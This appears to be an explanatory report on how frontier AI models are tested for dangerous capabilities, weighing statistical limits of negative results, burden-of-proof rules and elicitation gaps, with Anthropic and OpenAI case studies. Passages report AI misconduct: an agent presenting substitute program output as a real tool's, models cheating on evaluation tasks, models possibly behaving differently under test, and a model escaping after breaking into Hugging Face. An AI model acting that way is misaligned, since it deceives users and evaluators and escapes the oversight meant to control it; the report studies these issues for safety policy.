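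Testing many capabilities creates a similar problem. If a model sits exactly at the limit on ten capabilities, and each independent test has a 5% chance of wrongly clearing it, the chance of at least one wrong clearance is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% among the ten tests, allowing each a 0.5% chance of error. For a limit of 1%, this raises the number of failures needed from 299 to 528 for each capability. The Simes correction, which Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also apply, ranks the results and can be less demanding. A correction matters most when the developer relaxes a separate set of safeguards after each clearance. If the developer relaxes safeguards only after the model is cleared on all ten capabilities, one capability at its limit already gives a 95% chance that they stay in place.

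When Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied these methods to published data, they found that several widely cited negative findings were underpowered for the limits their policy claims implied. An underpowered test has too little chance of supporting a conclusion even if the conclusion is true. An extreme example is using ten runs to show that a model's success rate is below 5%. A model with a 5% success rate would fail all ten runs 60% of the time, so even ten failures could not justify the claim. The finding shows that the evaluators had too little data to conclude that the models were not dangerous, but it does not show that they were.

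Kaur (2026) found a similar shortage in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from the company laboratory APIsec Research Labs. The preprint covers eight test suites that developers cite as evidence of safety, most of which measure how often a model gives harmful answers. Seven of the eight have at least the 299 prompts needed for a limit of 1%. The largest has 2,100, which is too few for a limit of 0.1%.

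### What the bound covers

This arithmetic concerns the success rate of one model on certain tasks, with a certain scaffold and budget. Extra runs reduce the statistical uncertainty about that rate without closing the elicitation gap. The earlier agent's scaffold cut off every command after ten seconds, but its exploit needed thirty. Its evaluators could run it 10,000 times, record 10,000 failures, and report with 95% confidence that its success rate was below 0.03%. They would be right about the agent they tested, but an attacker with a working scaffold might succeed on the first attempt.

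The same is true of the choice of tasks. Kaur notes that a clean result puts no upper limit on the rate of harm in real use unless the evaluators can justify an assumption that links the test to real use. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski prove in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (ICML 2026) that enough tasks drawn at random from a known source will reveal a model's average performance, whatever kind of model it is. They also prove that finite testing from the outside cannot generally establish a claim about every task in a large family, because the exceptions may all lie among the untested tasks.

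Wu and colleagues' reasoning about rare errors in a model that seems perfect also applies to rare successes in a model that seems harmless. Suppose a harmful request has a billion versions and the model gives real help with 1,000 of them. Evaluators who try 100,000 versions at random will miss all 1,000 about 90% of the time. The average success rate is tiny, but an attacker who finds one of the 1,000 can keep using it. Testing is more informative when the tested and untested tasks have a known connection. Wu and colleagues give the example of a family of simple mathematical functions in which any wrong function gives wrong answers on exactly half of all inputs, so a few random checks expose it. Nobody has shown that dangerous capabilities have this kind of structure.

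The calculation also assumes that runs are independent, which is often untrue. If an agent fails a task because it lacks a fact, it will probably fail the next run for the same reason. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs in each group of related runs and ρ is the correlation within a group. With 300 runs in groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so the 300 runs are equivalent to about 88 independent ones. The highest success rate consistent with 300 failures then rises from 1% to roughly 3%. Likewise, when a human expert tries a hundred prompts and adapts each one to the last reply, Kaur counts the campaign as a single trial.

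However, a single campaign can provide strong evidence if it separates dangerous models from safe ones. In one of Kaur's illustrations, a campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine, because a failure is nine times as likely with a safe model. Evaluators can measure the 90% by running the campaign on a model that they know has the ability (a positive control). This answers Barnett and Thiergart better than more runs would, because it tests the elicitation itself. But it assumes that the new model responds to elicitation as the control did. If the new model behaves differently when it recognises a test, the failure is weaker evidence than the calculation suggests, so Mahran's condition of cooperation still applies.

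### How far each side gets

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi show that a negative result can support a precise claim, such as that a model succeeds in fewer than 1% of attempts at a given set of tasks under stated conditions. They also give evaluators a way to calculate how many runs the claim requires. This does not refute Barnett and Thiergart, who are concerned with the tasks, scaffolds and budgets that the evaluators did not try. They show that a developer needs some further reason to extend the result to these untested cases, but not that every such reason is bad, and on misuse they allow that a good one could exist.

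The reason has to be better for more capable models. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) considers an argument from inability good for systems with low enough capabilities, but says confidence in it should fall as test results approach the threshold. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer and his co-authors likewise ask developers to show a large safety margin. They also expect the argument to stop working for systems that can automate half of all cognitive tasks, because such systems would probably have some dangerous capabilities.

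Barnett and Thiergart would keep testing models, and they recommend outside audits and conservative limits as partial improvements. They think a developer must act no later than when a test gives a positive result, and that waiting for one may mean acting too late.

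## Who should carry the burden of proof when tests are inconclusive

When test results are unclear, a developer still has to release the model, restrict it or keep it in the laboratory.

One view is that if tests leave doubt about whether a model has crossed a risk threshold, its developer should act as if it has. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic took this position in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, when the company launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. He did not claim to know that the model was dangerous, but said Anthropic wanted to "bias towards caution" if it could not tell whether the model would help a novice terrorist make a far more destructive weapon.

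The main argument for this view is that only one of the two possible mistakes can be reversed. A developer that guards a harmless model too strictly can relax the safeguards later, but if it guards a dangerous model too loosely and someone uses the model to start an epidemic, the harm can't be undone. The developer's incentives also matter, because it runs the tests and decides how much to spend on them. If unclear results left the lighter rules in place, a developer would benefit from testing badly.

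According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), determining whether a model has crossed a threshold takes longer as models approach it. A developer that waits for a clear answer will therefore wait longest over the models most likely to have crossed, when waiting is most dangerous.

Opponents answer that some doubt always remains, so a developer that acts on any doubt has to treat every capable model as dangerous, and the threshold no longer distinguishes between them. The safeguards also cost money, slow research and hinder legitimate users.

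Stronger safeguards are worth their cost when p × L is greater than C, where p is the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, L is the expected loss the safeguards would prevent if it has, and C is their cost. This means the developer should act when p is greater than C/L. Suppose the safeguards cost $100 million and, for a model that has crossed, would cut the chance of a $100 billion catastrophe by one percentage point. L is then $1 billion, and the developer should act once p exceeds 10%. If they would cut the chance by only a tenth of a point, L is $100 million, and the safeguards would only break even if the developer were certain that the model had crossed. Two people can therefore interpret the test results in the same way but disagree about the burden of proof because they have different views of how often a capable model would lead to a catastrophe.

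### Three rules

Developers could settle unclear cases by any of three rules:

- Under a proof rule, the developer adds stronger safeguards once it has shown that the model has the dangerous capability. Until then, the lighter ones stay.
- Under a rule-out rule, the developer adds stronger safeguards unless it has shown that the model lacks the capability.
- Under a safety-case rule, the developer may not go ahead until someone has accepted a written argument that doing so is safe.

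*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A developer can argue either that the model lacks a dangerous capability or that the safeguards would hold even if the model had it. The second argument doesn't require settling what the model can do.

Researchers thought developers would need the second kind of argument. In Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* (January 2025), Lawrence Chan of METR expected developers to shift from claiming that an AI cannot do dangerous things to claiming that it cannot do them while people watch it very closely. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research predicted in the same article that arguments from inability would fail within a year. Chan also warned that tests of countermeasures such as close monitoring were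 still rudimentary, so a developer that changed its argument would not necessarily have better evidence.

It matters a lot who has to accept the safety case. Unless a law gives that decision to someone else, the company judges its own argument. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) object to this in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, pointing out that governments do not let food and drug manufacturers be the only judges of their products' safety. They want outsiders to help set the thresholds as well as check them.

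### One set of scores under all three rules

Anthropic's biological tests of Opus 4 show how much the choice of rule matters, because the results conflicted. A model would cross the threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model that crossed it would need AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards instead of the baseline ASL-2.

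In one trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only basic internet resources scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 63%. Anthropic calls the ratio between the two scores the uplift. Its threat analysis suggested that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, and 5 or more would add significant risk.

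In a separate evaluation, the model worked as an agent on two long virology tasks. A score below 50% would help rule out the threshold, a score above 80% would count towards ASL-3, and a score in between would call for more evaluation. Anthropic also compared the model's answers with experts' answers to 33 questions about biological weapons. It ran the same tests on Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model that it released at the same time.

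| Test | Reassuring result | Worrying result | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift in the planning trial | 2.8 or less | 5 or more | 2.53 | 1.70 |
| Virology task 1 | below 50% | above 80% | 83% | 55% |
| Virology task 2 | below 50% | above 80% | 72% | 63.5% |
| Questions answered better than experts | below 27 of 33 | 27 of 33 or more | 17 | 17 |

The evidence from experts was also mixed. Biosecurity specialists from the consulting firm Deloitte reported that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process but made errors that would have stopped many people from succeeding. In the planning trial, every participant's plan contained critical failures.

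Under the proof rule, Opus 4 would probably have kept the lighter safeguards. One score was above 80%, but nobody had shown that a novice using the model could produce a weapon, and the failed plans suggested that a novice could not.

Under the rule-out rule, Opus 4 needs ASL-3. Its uplift of 2.53 was within the acceptable range, but the estimate came from very small groups, and Anthropic gave each group's average a margin of error of 13 percentage points. If the true averages were 20% and 68%, both well inside those margins, the uplift would be 3.4. Anthropic judged the result too close to the limit to rule the threshold out, and applied ASL-3.

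Under the safety-case rule, Anthropic would have had to argue mainly from its safeguards, since it could not confidently argue that the model lacked the dangerous capability. It did make such an argument in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), arguing that its protections against CBRN misuse meet its own standard. An independent reviewer with the power to refuse the release could have asked for further tests, and the release would have waited for them.

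Sonnet 4 is a harder case for the rule-out rule. Both of its virology scores fell in the middle range, so a developer that required a reassuring result on every test could not have cleared it. Anthropic weighed the evidence as a whole and kept the model under ASL-2. The Deloitte specialists had found it similar to its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and its uplift was well below the limit, although the uplift trial had used an earlier and probably less capable version of Sonnet 4. Anthropic planned more testing but did not expect it to change the decision. The strictness of a rule-out rule therefore depends on how many doubtful results the developer will tolerate.

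### Four decisions made in doubt

Anthropic's decision on Opus 4 was the first of a series. The company based it partly on a comparison with Sonnet 3.7, which it had judged far enough below the threshold for ASL-2 to suffice. Opus 4 was clearly better on some of the proxy tasks, and several outside testers told Anthropic that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, Ho and Berg asked how the company had reached its conclusion from such tests.

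A commenter on the forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* was puzzled by the difference between a model that has reached ASL-3 and one that its developer treats as if it had. The safeguards are the same, but provisionally treating a model as ASL-3 is easier to reverse, because the developer only has to complete the evaluation, not explain how a dangerous model became safe. Anthropic said it might return Opus 4 to ASL-2 if further testing showed that the model had not crossed the ASL-3 threshold.

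OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI wrote in the *ChatGPT agent* system card that it had no "definitive evidence" that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, its threshold for High capability, but it applied the safeguards for that level anyway.

The test results explain the hesitation. The agent scored below the average of human experts at correcting faulty laboratory protocols, and it did no better than earlier models on a set of virology questions. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risk, gave it ten very hard questions that required searching the scientific literature. The agent answered four, compared with an average of 1.5 for OpenAI's earlier model o3. It also designed DNA fragments almost perfectly in nearly every run. But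 when it could not install a biological design tool, it wrote substitute programs and presented their output as the tool's.

Seven biosafety and biosecurity experts each spent three to five hours with a version of the agent that did not refuse requests. They thought it could considerably help graduate students and others with laboratory experience. Beginners would still need practical skills, and the agent's mistakes could make even a partly experienced person waste months of work and thousands of dollars. They were more worried about a persistent novice with resources.

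OpenAI based its decision mainly on how small gains had added up. Its previous models had already been close to the High threshold, and each later improvement looked minor on its own. A developer that only asks whether each new model is much more dangerous than the last can cross a threshold even if the answer is always no.

Boaz Barak of OpenAI conceded in Fortune (2025) that the company could not say for sure that the model could give a novice this help, but thought releasing it without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nuclear and biological security nonprofit, praised the decision in *Risky Business* as the kind of precaution that emerging technologies require. The following month, OpenAI used nearly the same wording when it treated GPT-5 as High in biology, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5*.

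OpenAI took the same approach to cybersecurity in February 2026. In *GPT-5.2-Codex*, it had described an earlier coding model as very capable in this area but below High. The *GPT-5.3-Codex system card* again reported no definitive evidence that the successor reached High, but OpenAI treated the model as High because it could not rule this out. The company trained the model to refuse harmful requests, used automated monitoring, and gave vetted users separate access to the advanced capabilities.

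OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was less careful to distinguish a precaution from a positive finding. He announced on X that GPT-5.3-Codex was the company's first model that "hits" High for cybersecurity (Fortune, 2026), which readers would have taken as a positive finding.

The fourth case, Astra, is the only one in which OpenAI or Anthropic soon replaced the doubt with a positive finding. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on expert assessments and several days of internal tests, but gave no scores. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

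On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, and this time it described the evidence. In a test built from recently disclosed software flaws, Astra had found and used two others that nobody had reported. It had built an attack that escaped a hardened browser's protections and ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web page. It had also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

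This is strong evidence of dangerous skill, but deciding that the threshold had been crossed still required judgement. One of OpenAI's two conditions requires zero-day exploits for "many" critical systems, and the published examples involve only a few. A company that insisted on a literal demonstration could have kept testing. OpenAI had its stricter controls under way 25 days before it made the positive finding. Under a rule that required proof first, only the lighter controls would have applied during those 25 days.

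### Thresholds that developers still ruled out

None of these developers assumes that a threshold has been crossed whenever there is doubt. OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT agent classed it as High in biology but below High in cybersecurity. The agent had performed about as well as o3 on hacking exercises. In two simulated networks, it could not complete the attack unaided or with hints, but it succeeded when the testers gave it part of the solution as code. OpenAI noted that these results were probably lower bounds. It had found the same kind of evidence insufficient to rule out a crossing in biology, but accepted it in cybersecurity because it considered the agent further from that threshold.

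Anthropic likewise ruled out the next level, ASL-4, for Opus 4, for three main reasons. Opus 4 performed about as well as Sonnet 3.7 on short computational biology tasks, it could not complete them consistently even with specialised tools, and expert testers thought it unlikely to give other experts much help with novel weapons. On a set of creative biology questions, Opus 4 scored 45% and Sonnet 3.7 scored 41%, but Anthropic treated the similar scores as only weak evidence, because comparing each model with its predecessor can miss gradual progress towards the threshold. The same problem of small gains led OpenAI to act on ChatGPT agent.

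In 2026, Anthropic judged that a much more capable model, Claude Mythos 5, had not crossed CB-2, its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. It made this judgment even though it acknowledged, in its June system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic later treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower CB-1 threshold but not CB-2.

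The two statements about Mythos 5 are compatible, because a model might save a skilled team months of work on a known pathogen and still be unable to help the team design a new one. But a general measure of uplift cannot distinguish these two abilities, so the finding that the threshold was not crossed depends on evidence about novel work specifically. That finding is also less reassuring than it sounds, since the model can help dangerous people without reaching the threshold.

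A rule-out rule would require Anthropic to show that Mythos 5 lacks the additional skill needed for novel weapons. Under a safety-case rule, Anthropic could instead show that its safeguards would stop well-resourced attackers from using that skill, even if the model had it. Showing this would be useful because the company had already conceded that the model could help such attackers in other ways.

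### How developers moved the burden

Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* explains that when the company launched Opus 4, its policy required stronger safeguards if a model had reached a threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below it. Anthropic therefore had the burden of showing that a model was far enough below the threshold.

Google used an earlier trigger. According to Newman and colleagues, the company reported in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview had passed its "early warning" level for cyberattacks. Google thought a revision in the following months might reach the actual threshold, so it accelerated work on safeguards. An early warning lets a developer prepare early without deciding that the current model is dangerous, but the developer still needs a rule for the next model.

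In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause the training of models whose capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. One reason given in the new policy, which Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* quotes, is that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, the result could be "a world that is less safe".

A developer can place the burden of proof on itself and still weaken the consequences of failing to meet it. Under the new policy, Anthropic gives its overall assessment of risk in the Risk Reports described earlier. This comes closer to a safety case, because the company has to report its models' scores and also explain why the models are acceptably safe in use. But a report does not amount to a safety-case rule unless somebody can reject it and stop the company.

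OpenAI's decisions on particular models moved it towards a rule that risks must be ruled out. By December 2025 it was planning as though its new models could pose a High cybersecurity risk, according to a short Bloomberg report (Coulton, 2025). In August 2026 OpenAI said that it required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, and in September it called for safety cases for frontier training. A rule that applies only before release does not cover a model that might attack other systems during training.

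Shlegeris's prediction turned out partly right. Within about four months, Anthropic could no longer rely on the argument that Opus 4 lacked the capabilities in its ASL-3 threshold, and OpenAI reached the same point with ChatGPT agent two months later. At higher thresholds, however, that argument remained usable well beyond the one year he predicted, as Anthropic's findings on CB-2 show.

### What precaution costs

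Presuming danger is more disruptive at OpenAI's Critical level than at its High level. Safeguards for High capability can wait until release, but OpenAI requires safeguards for Critical capability during development too, so a false alarm at that level can stop work inside the company.

In August 2026 OpenAI reported that the stricter security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its frontier research. It had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. A significant number of Astra workloads were also delayed until more secure computing environments were available, and OpenAI moved safety and alignment research first to reduce the disruption to it.

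OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Not all of this burden came from the presumption about Astra. OpenAI introduced many of the controls because other models had broken into Hugging Face. That incident also shows the harm of the opposite presumption. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not been monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do.

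Users also bear some of the consequences. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity and long tasks largely unrelated to security. ChatGPT users may be able to review a paused action and continue, but tasks run through OpenAI's API stop. Defenders have particular reason to object because they need the same skill at finding flaws that makes the model dangerous.

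Even an accurate filter can block mostly legitimate requests when attacks are rare. Suppose users send 10 million requests, of which 100 are malicious. A filter that catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others will block 95 malicious requests and about 10,000 legitimate ones, so more than 99% of the requests it blocks are legitimate.

Developers can keep the precaution while restricting legitimate users less. Anthropic designed its ASL-3 filters to block extended help with CBRN weapons, not single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula of a nerve agent. It also exempts vetted organisations from some of the filters. OpenAI planned to start with a small group of testers for Astra's advanced security work and then widen access for defenders. These arrangements help established institutions more than independent researchers who cannot prove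 their good intentions.

Anthropic's argument about competitors is strongest against a complete pause, because the public may be worse off if a careful company stops and a careless one takes its customers. It is weaker against safeguards that a company can apply while continuing to sell its model. Anthropic launched Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections in place and reported only a moderate increase in computing costs from its filters. A developer might reasonably agree to apply such safeguards whenever it can't rule out that a model has crossed the threshold, while demanding stronger evidence before it halts training.

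### Scores that overstate the danger

The downsides would be easier to defend if high scores reliably indicated real danger. Critics doubt that they do, especially in biology. The LessWrong post *GPT Agent Is Standing By* quotes Barak's answer to people who think models only provide information anyone could find by searching. The evidence most favourable to these sceptics comes from laboratories, where people need more than information.

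In the laboratory trial mentioned at the start, Hong and colleagues randomly assigned the 153 novices to work either with mid-2025 AI models and the internet or with the internet alone. Of those with the models, 5.2% completed the full set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. Based on written tests from the same period, most people would have expected the group with the models to do clearly better.

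The result weakens the case that models of that generation gave novices a large practical advantage, but it does not exclude a moderate one. If the groups were about equal in size, the percentages correspond to roughly four people finishing in one group and five in the other. A standard approximate 95% interval for the ratio between the two completion rates then runs from about 0.2 to 2.8, so the models could have cut success sharply or nearly tripled it. Citing the trial as proof of safety is the same mistake as declaring a capability absent after ten failed runs.

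The trial also tested beginners, whereas the experts who examined ChatGPT agent expected it to help trained people most. The models it tested were more than a year older than Mythos 5. The trial gives some reason to think the 2025 precautions were stricter than necessary against novices, but very little reason to relax the 2026 ones.

Some scores overstate danger because of how evaluators calculate them. In Anthropic's planning trial, participants with Opus 4 scored 63% on average, although every plan contained an error that would make it fail. Participants got credit for the correct steps, but a real attacker would need to get every critical step right.

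Opus 4 scored 72% on the second virology task, where a success meant that at least one of five attempts worked. If the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, a success rate of only about 22% per attempt would produce roughly this score, because 1 − 0.78^5 is about 0.71. A novice with five different laboratory protocols may not know which one is correct and could spend weeks finding out, whereas a hacker can see at once whether an exploit works.

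Anthropic also gave its decision-makers the highest score that any version of a model had reached on each test during training. Different versions had different strengths, so the combined scores could describe a model more capable than any single version. This is a sensible allowance for abilities that the final version may have but did not show, if the developer has to rule out that the model crossed a threshold. A developer that had to prove danger could not use the combined scores in the same way.

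Cheating makes some scores even harder to interpret. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In June 2026, METR put GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at either 11.3 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model had cheated.

Counting a cheated run as a success credits the model with work it did not do, but counting it as a failure may underestimate a model that might have managed the task without the shortcut. Under a proof rule, a developer would have to act on METR's lower figure. Under a rule-out rule, the developer would have to assume the higher figure until evaluators had closed the shortcuts and rerun the tasks. For a threshold that concerns a model acting on its own, evaluators should also read the cheated runs, because a model that gets around its testers' restrictions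 may be showing the skill that the threshold describes.

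## How far test scores fall short of what the same model can do

A test score can understate what a model can do, and the shortfall is called the elicitation gap. To estimate it, researchers test the same model twice, first in the ordinary way and then with a larger budget, more attempts or a better scaffold. The difference between the two scores is a minimum estimate, because another set-up might raise the score further.

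### Larger budgets

In June 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a broad comparison of this kind, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026). The paper covers up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. The main experiment ran three Anthropic models and three OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge. For the other two benchmarks, both in cybersecurity, the paper reuses existing results from ten models for one and five for the other.

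They made three changes to the usual way of testing:

- They raised the token budget to between 5 million and 30 million per run on the main benchmarks. The cybersecurity runs had up to 50 million or 100 million.
- They used context compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a run passed 130,000 tokens, the model summarised the earlier steps and continued from the summary.
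- They let the model submit up to 999 answers per run. A separate model ended the run if three answers in a row amounted to the same thing.

In the main experiment, each model did ten runs of each of the 398 tasks, for a total of nearly 24,000 runs across all models. In five of the ten, the model got no feedback except confirmation that its answer had been saved. In the other five, it learned whether the answer was right or how many points it had earned. The cybersecurity runs all had feedback.

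For each run, the researchers recorded how many tokens the model had used when it first reached its best score, so they could calculate the average score at any smaller budget. Suppose a model attempts a task ten times, with a limit of 10 million tokens per attempt, and succeeds three times, after 500,000, 3 million and 8 million tokens. Its average score is 10% at a budget of 1 million tokens, 20% at 5 million and 30% at 10 million.

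AISI's *More compute, more capability*, an article on the same research, calls a graph of these scores a capability curve. If the curve is still rising where the test stops, the score is a lower bound. Some of the seven failed runs in the example might have succeeded with more tokens.

The table shows the average gain when the researchers raised the token budget from what published tests usually allow to their own. Where published budgets vary, the table uses the largest as the starting point. The last column gives the average gain per tenfold increase in tokens.

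| Benchmark | What it tests | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Expert mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions from many fields | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | Tasks in a computer's command line | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
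| SWE-Bench Pro | Real software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | Answers to medical questions | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The TerminalBench score rose by only 1.3 points, but the budget grew by little more than a third. If the same rate held, a tenfold increase would add about 9 points. An evaluator who started from a smaller budget would also have found a larger gap. AISI reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%.

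The gains varied widely between models. The FrontierMath average is also imprecise because it covers only 12 of the benchmark's problems, each worth more than 8 points.

### More attempts and feedback

Allowing more than one submission raised success on all five main benchmarks. From the first submission to the best one, success rose by 6 points on FrontierMath, 10 on TerminalBench, 14 on both SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, and 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. These gains overlap with those in the table, so the two sets should not be added together. Feedback made the most difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where resubmission added 25 points with feedback and 9 without it.

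Whether an evaluator should include feedback depends on how quickly the attacker would get it. A hacker testing an exploit usually gets feedback quickly, while a novice following a laboratory protocol usually does not.

The scores without feedback may also be too high, because McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any of its answers was right, even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one. A real user would need some way of choosing the right answer. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer, success fell on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench.

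Evaluators can also divide a budget among several shorter runs. When the researchers split the same number of tokens among ten runs and gave credit if any of them succeeded, average success on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 42% to 61%. On FrontierMath, the average rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and success fell for the three newest models. Ten short attempts may therefore underestimate a new model on tasks that need one long attempt.

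### A time horizon of 2 hours or 14

AISI also measures time horizons in cybersecurity, but at an 80% success rate instead of METR's 50%. A model's horizon is how long a human expert would need for an exercise that the model should complete in 80% of attempts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

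AISI estimates the horizon for frontier models at roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. For each figure, it counts any run that had not succeeded within the token limit as a failure, fits a curve relating success to the length of the exercise, and finds the length at which the curve passes 80%.

Suppose a model attempts a 10-hour exercise ten times, and two runs succeed within 2.5 million tokens and nine within 50 million. The same ten runs give a success rate of 20% at the lower token limit and 90% at the higher one. Differences like this on the longer exercises change the model's estimated time horizon.

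AISI estimated that giving the models 20 times as many tokens made their time horizon seven times as long. If a developer had set its indicative threshold at 8 hours, these models would have been at a quarter of the threshold with the smaller budget and well past it with the larger one.

A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first, because they usually need the most tokens. AISI found that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, and millions for one that takes an hour. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which AISI published in March 2026 with results from Irregular, reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's exercises only when it raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI estimates that The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed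 it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

Many attackers could afford such budgets. The average run with a limit of 50 million tokens cost AISI about $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60. At the average price, running each of 71 exercises five times would cost about $3,550.

The 14-hour figure is much less certain than the direction of the change. AISI's longest exercise takes 12 hours and only six take 8 hours or more, so the estimate extrapolates beyond the tasks tested. AISI had earlier found that success rates without the 2.5-million-token cap were too high to calculate horizons. It had also reported that Claude Mythos Preview completed the six longest exercises on every attempt within the cap, which is hard to reconcile with a frontier horizon of only 2 hours under the same cap. The estimate can be lowered by models sometimes failing exercises that people finish quickly,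 but it also depends heavily on the choice of models and on a handful of long exercises.

The gap is wider for newer models. Before November 2025, extra tokens rarely helped much, because many models lost track of their work or could not recover from mistakes. Among models released in the year before AISI's estimate, time horizons grew about 60% faster at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. One recent model's horizon rose from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours with the larger budget.

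McFadyen and colleagues compared newer models with older ones on six benchmarks. They found that the newer models solved more tasks on all six, and solved them more consistently on all but HealthBench. Reductions in the number of tokens the models needed were less widespread.

A developer that uses a fixed token budget to compare models fairly will therefore tend to underestimate the newest ones most. AISI keeps the 2.5-million-token cap for such comparisons but also tests models with much larger budgets. A developer needs these larger-budget tests when deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold.

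### Better scaffolds

A model needs a suitable scaffold to use a large budget well. Meta's *CYBERSECEVAL 2* (2024) includes buffer-overflow tests, in which a model must exploit a program by sending it more data than the program has set aside space for. GPT-4 Turbo scored 5% on these tests. Meta's researchers concluded that language models in their present state were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack and defence.

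Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, thought the test was unrealistically difficult. The model had to produce the winning input immediately from the program's code, without writing out its reasoning or running the program. Their scaffold, Project Naptime, provided tools for reading code, running Python scripts and watching the program as it ran, and automatically checked the model's solutions. With it, GPT-4 Turbo scored 71% with one attempt per test and 100% with ten.

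Extra attempts alone would not have produced this result. With Meta's original prompt, 20 attempts raised GPT-4 Turbo's score only to 20%, all from partial solutions. The Naptime scaffold did little for the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, which scored 21% after 20 attempts with it and 19% without it. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored low partly because of its instructions. Its score after 20 attempts rose from 26% to as much as 72% when Glazunov and Brand added a sentence telling it to find and exploit a vulnerability.

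The gap came from how Meta tested the model. Google had been developing Naptime since mid-2023, so testers could have used similar methods when Meta published its results in April 2024.

The gain was smaller on a second set of tests, which covered more complicated memory errors. GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 16% to 76% with 20 attempts, but some of the increase came from better crash detection, and some tests had an unintended easy solution. After removing that solution, Glazunov and Brand measured 55% with Naptime and 32% with the original prompt, again with 20 attempts and the better crash detection.

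They still thought models had to improve substantially before they could make much difference to security researchers' daily work. The low score Meta reported on the buffer-overflow tests greatly understated what GPT-4 Turbo could do, though Meta's broader conclusion may have been right.

A disagreement over RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research tasks, is harder to interpret. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, by Zach Stein-Perlman of the website AI Lab Watch, compares two scores for an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, often called Sonnet 3.6. It reports that Anthropic obtained 0.21 and METR obtained 0.51 on the same part of the benchmark, where 0 matches the solution the model is given at the start and 1 matches an expert's. Anthropic's score for the next model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was 0.24. The gap between the two testers' scores for the same model was therefore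 about ten times the gap between Anthropic's scores for the two models.

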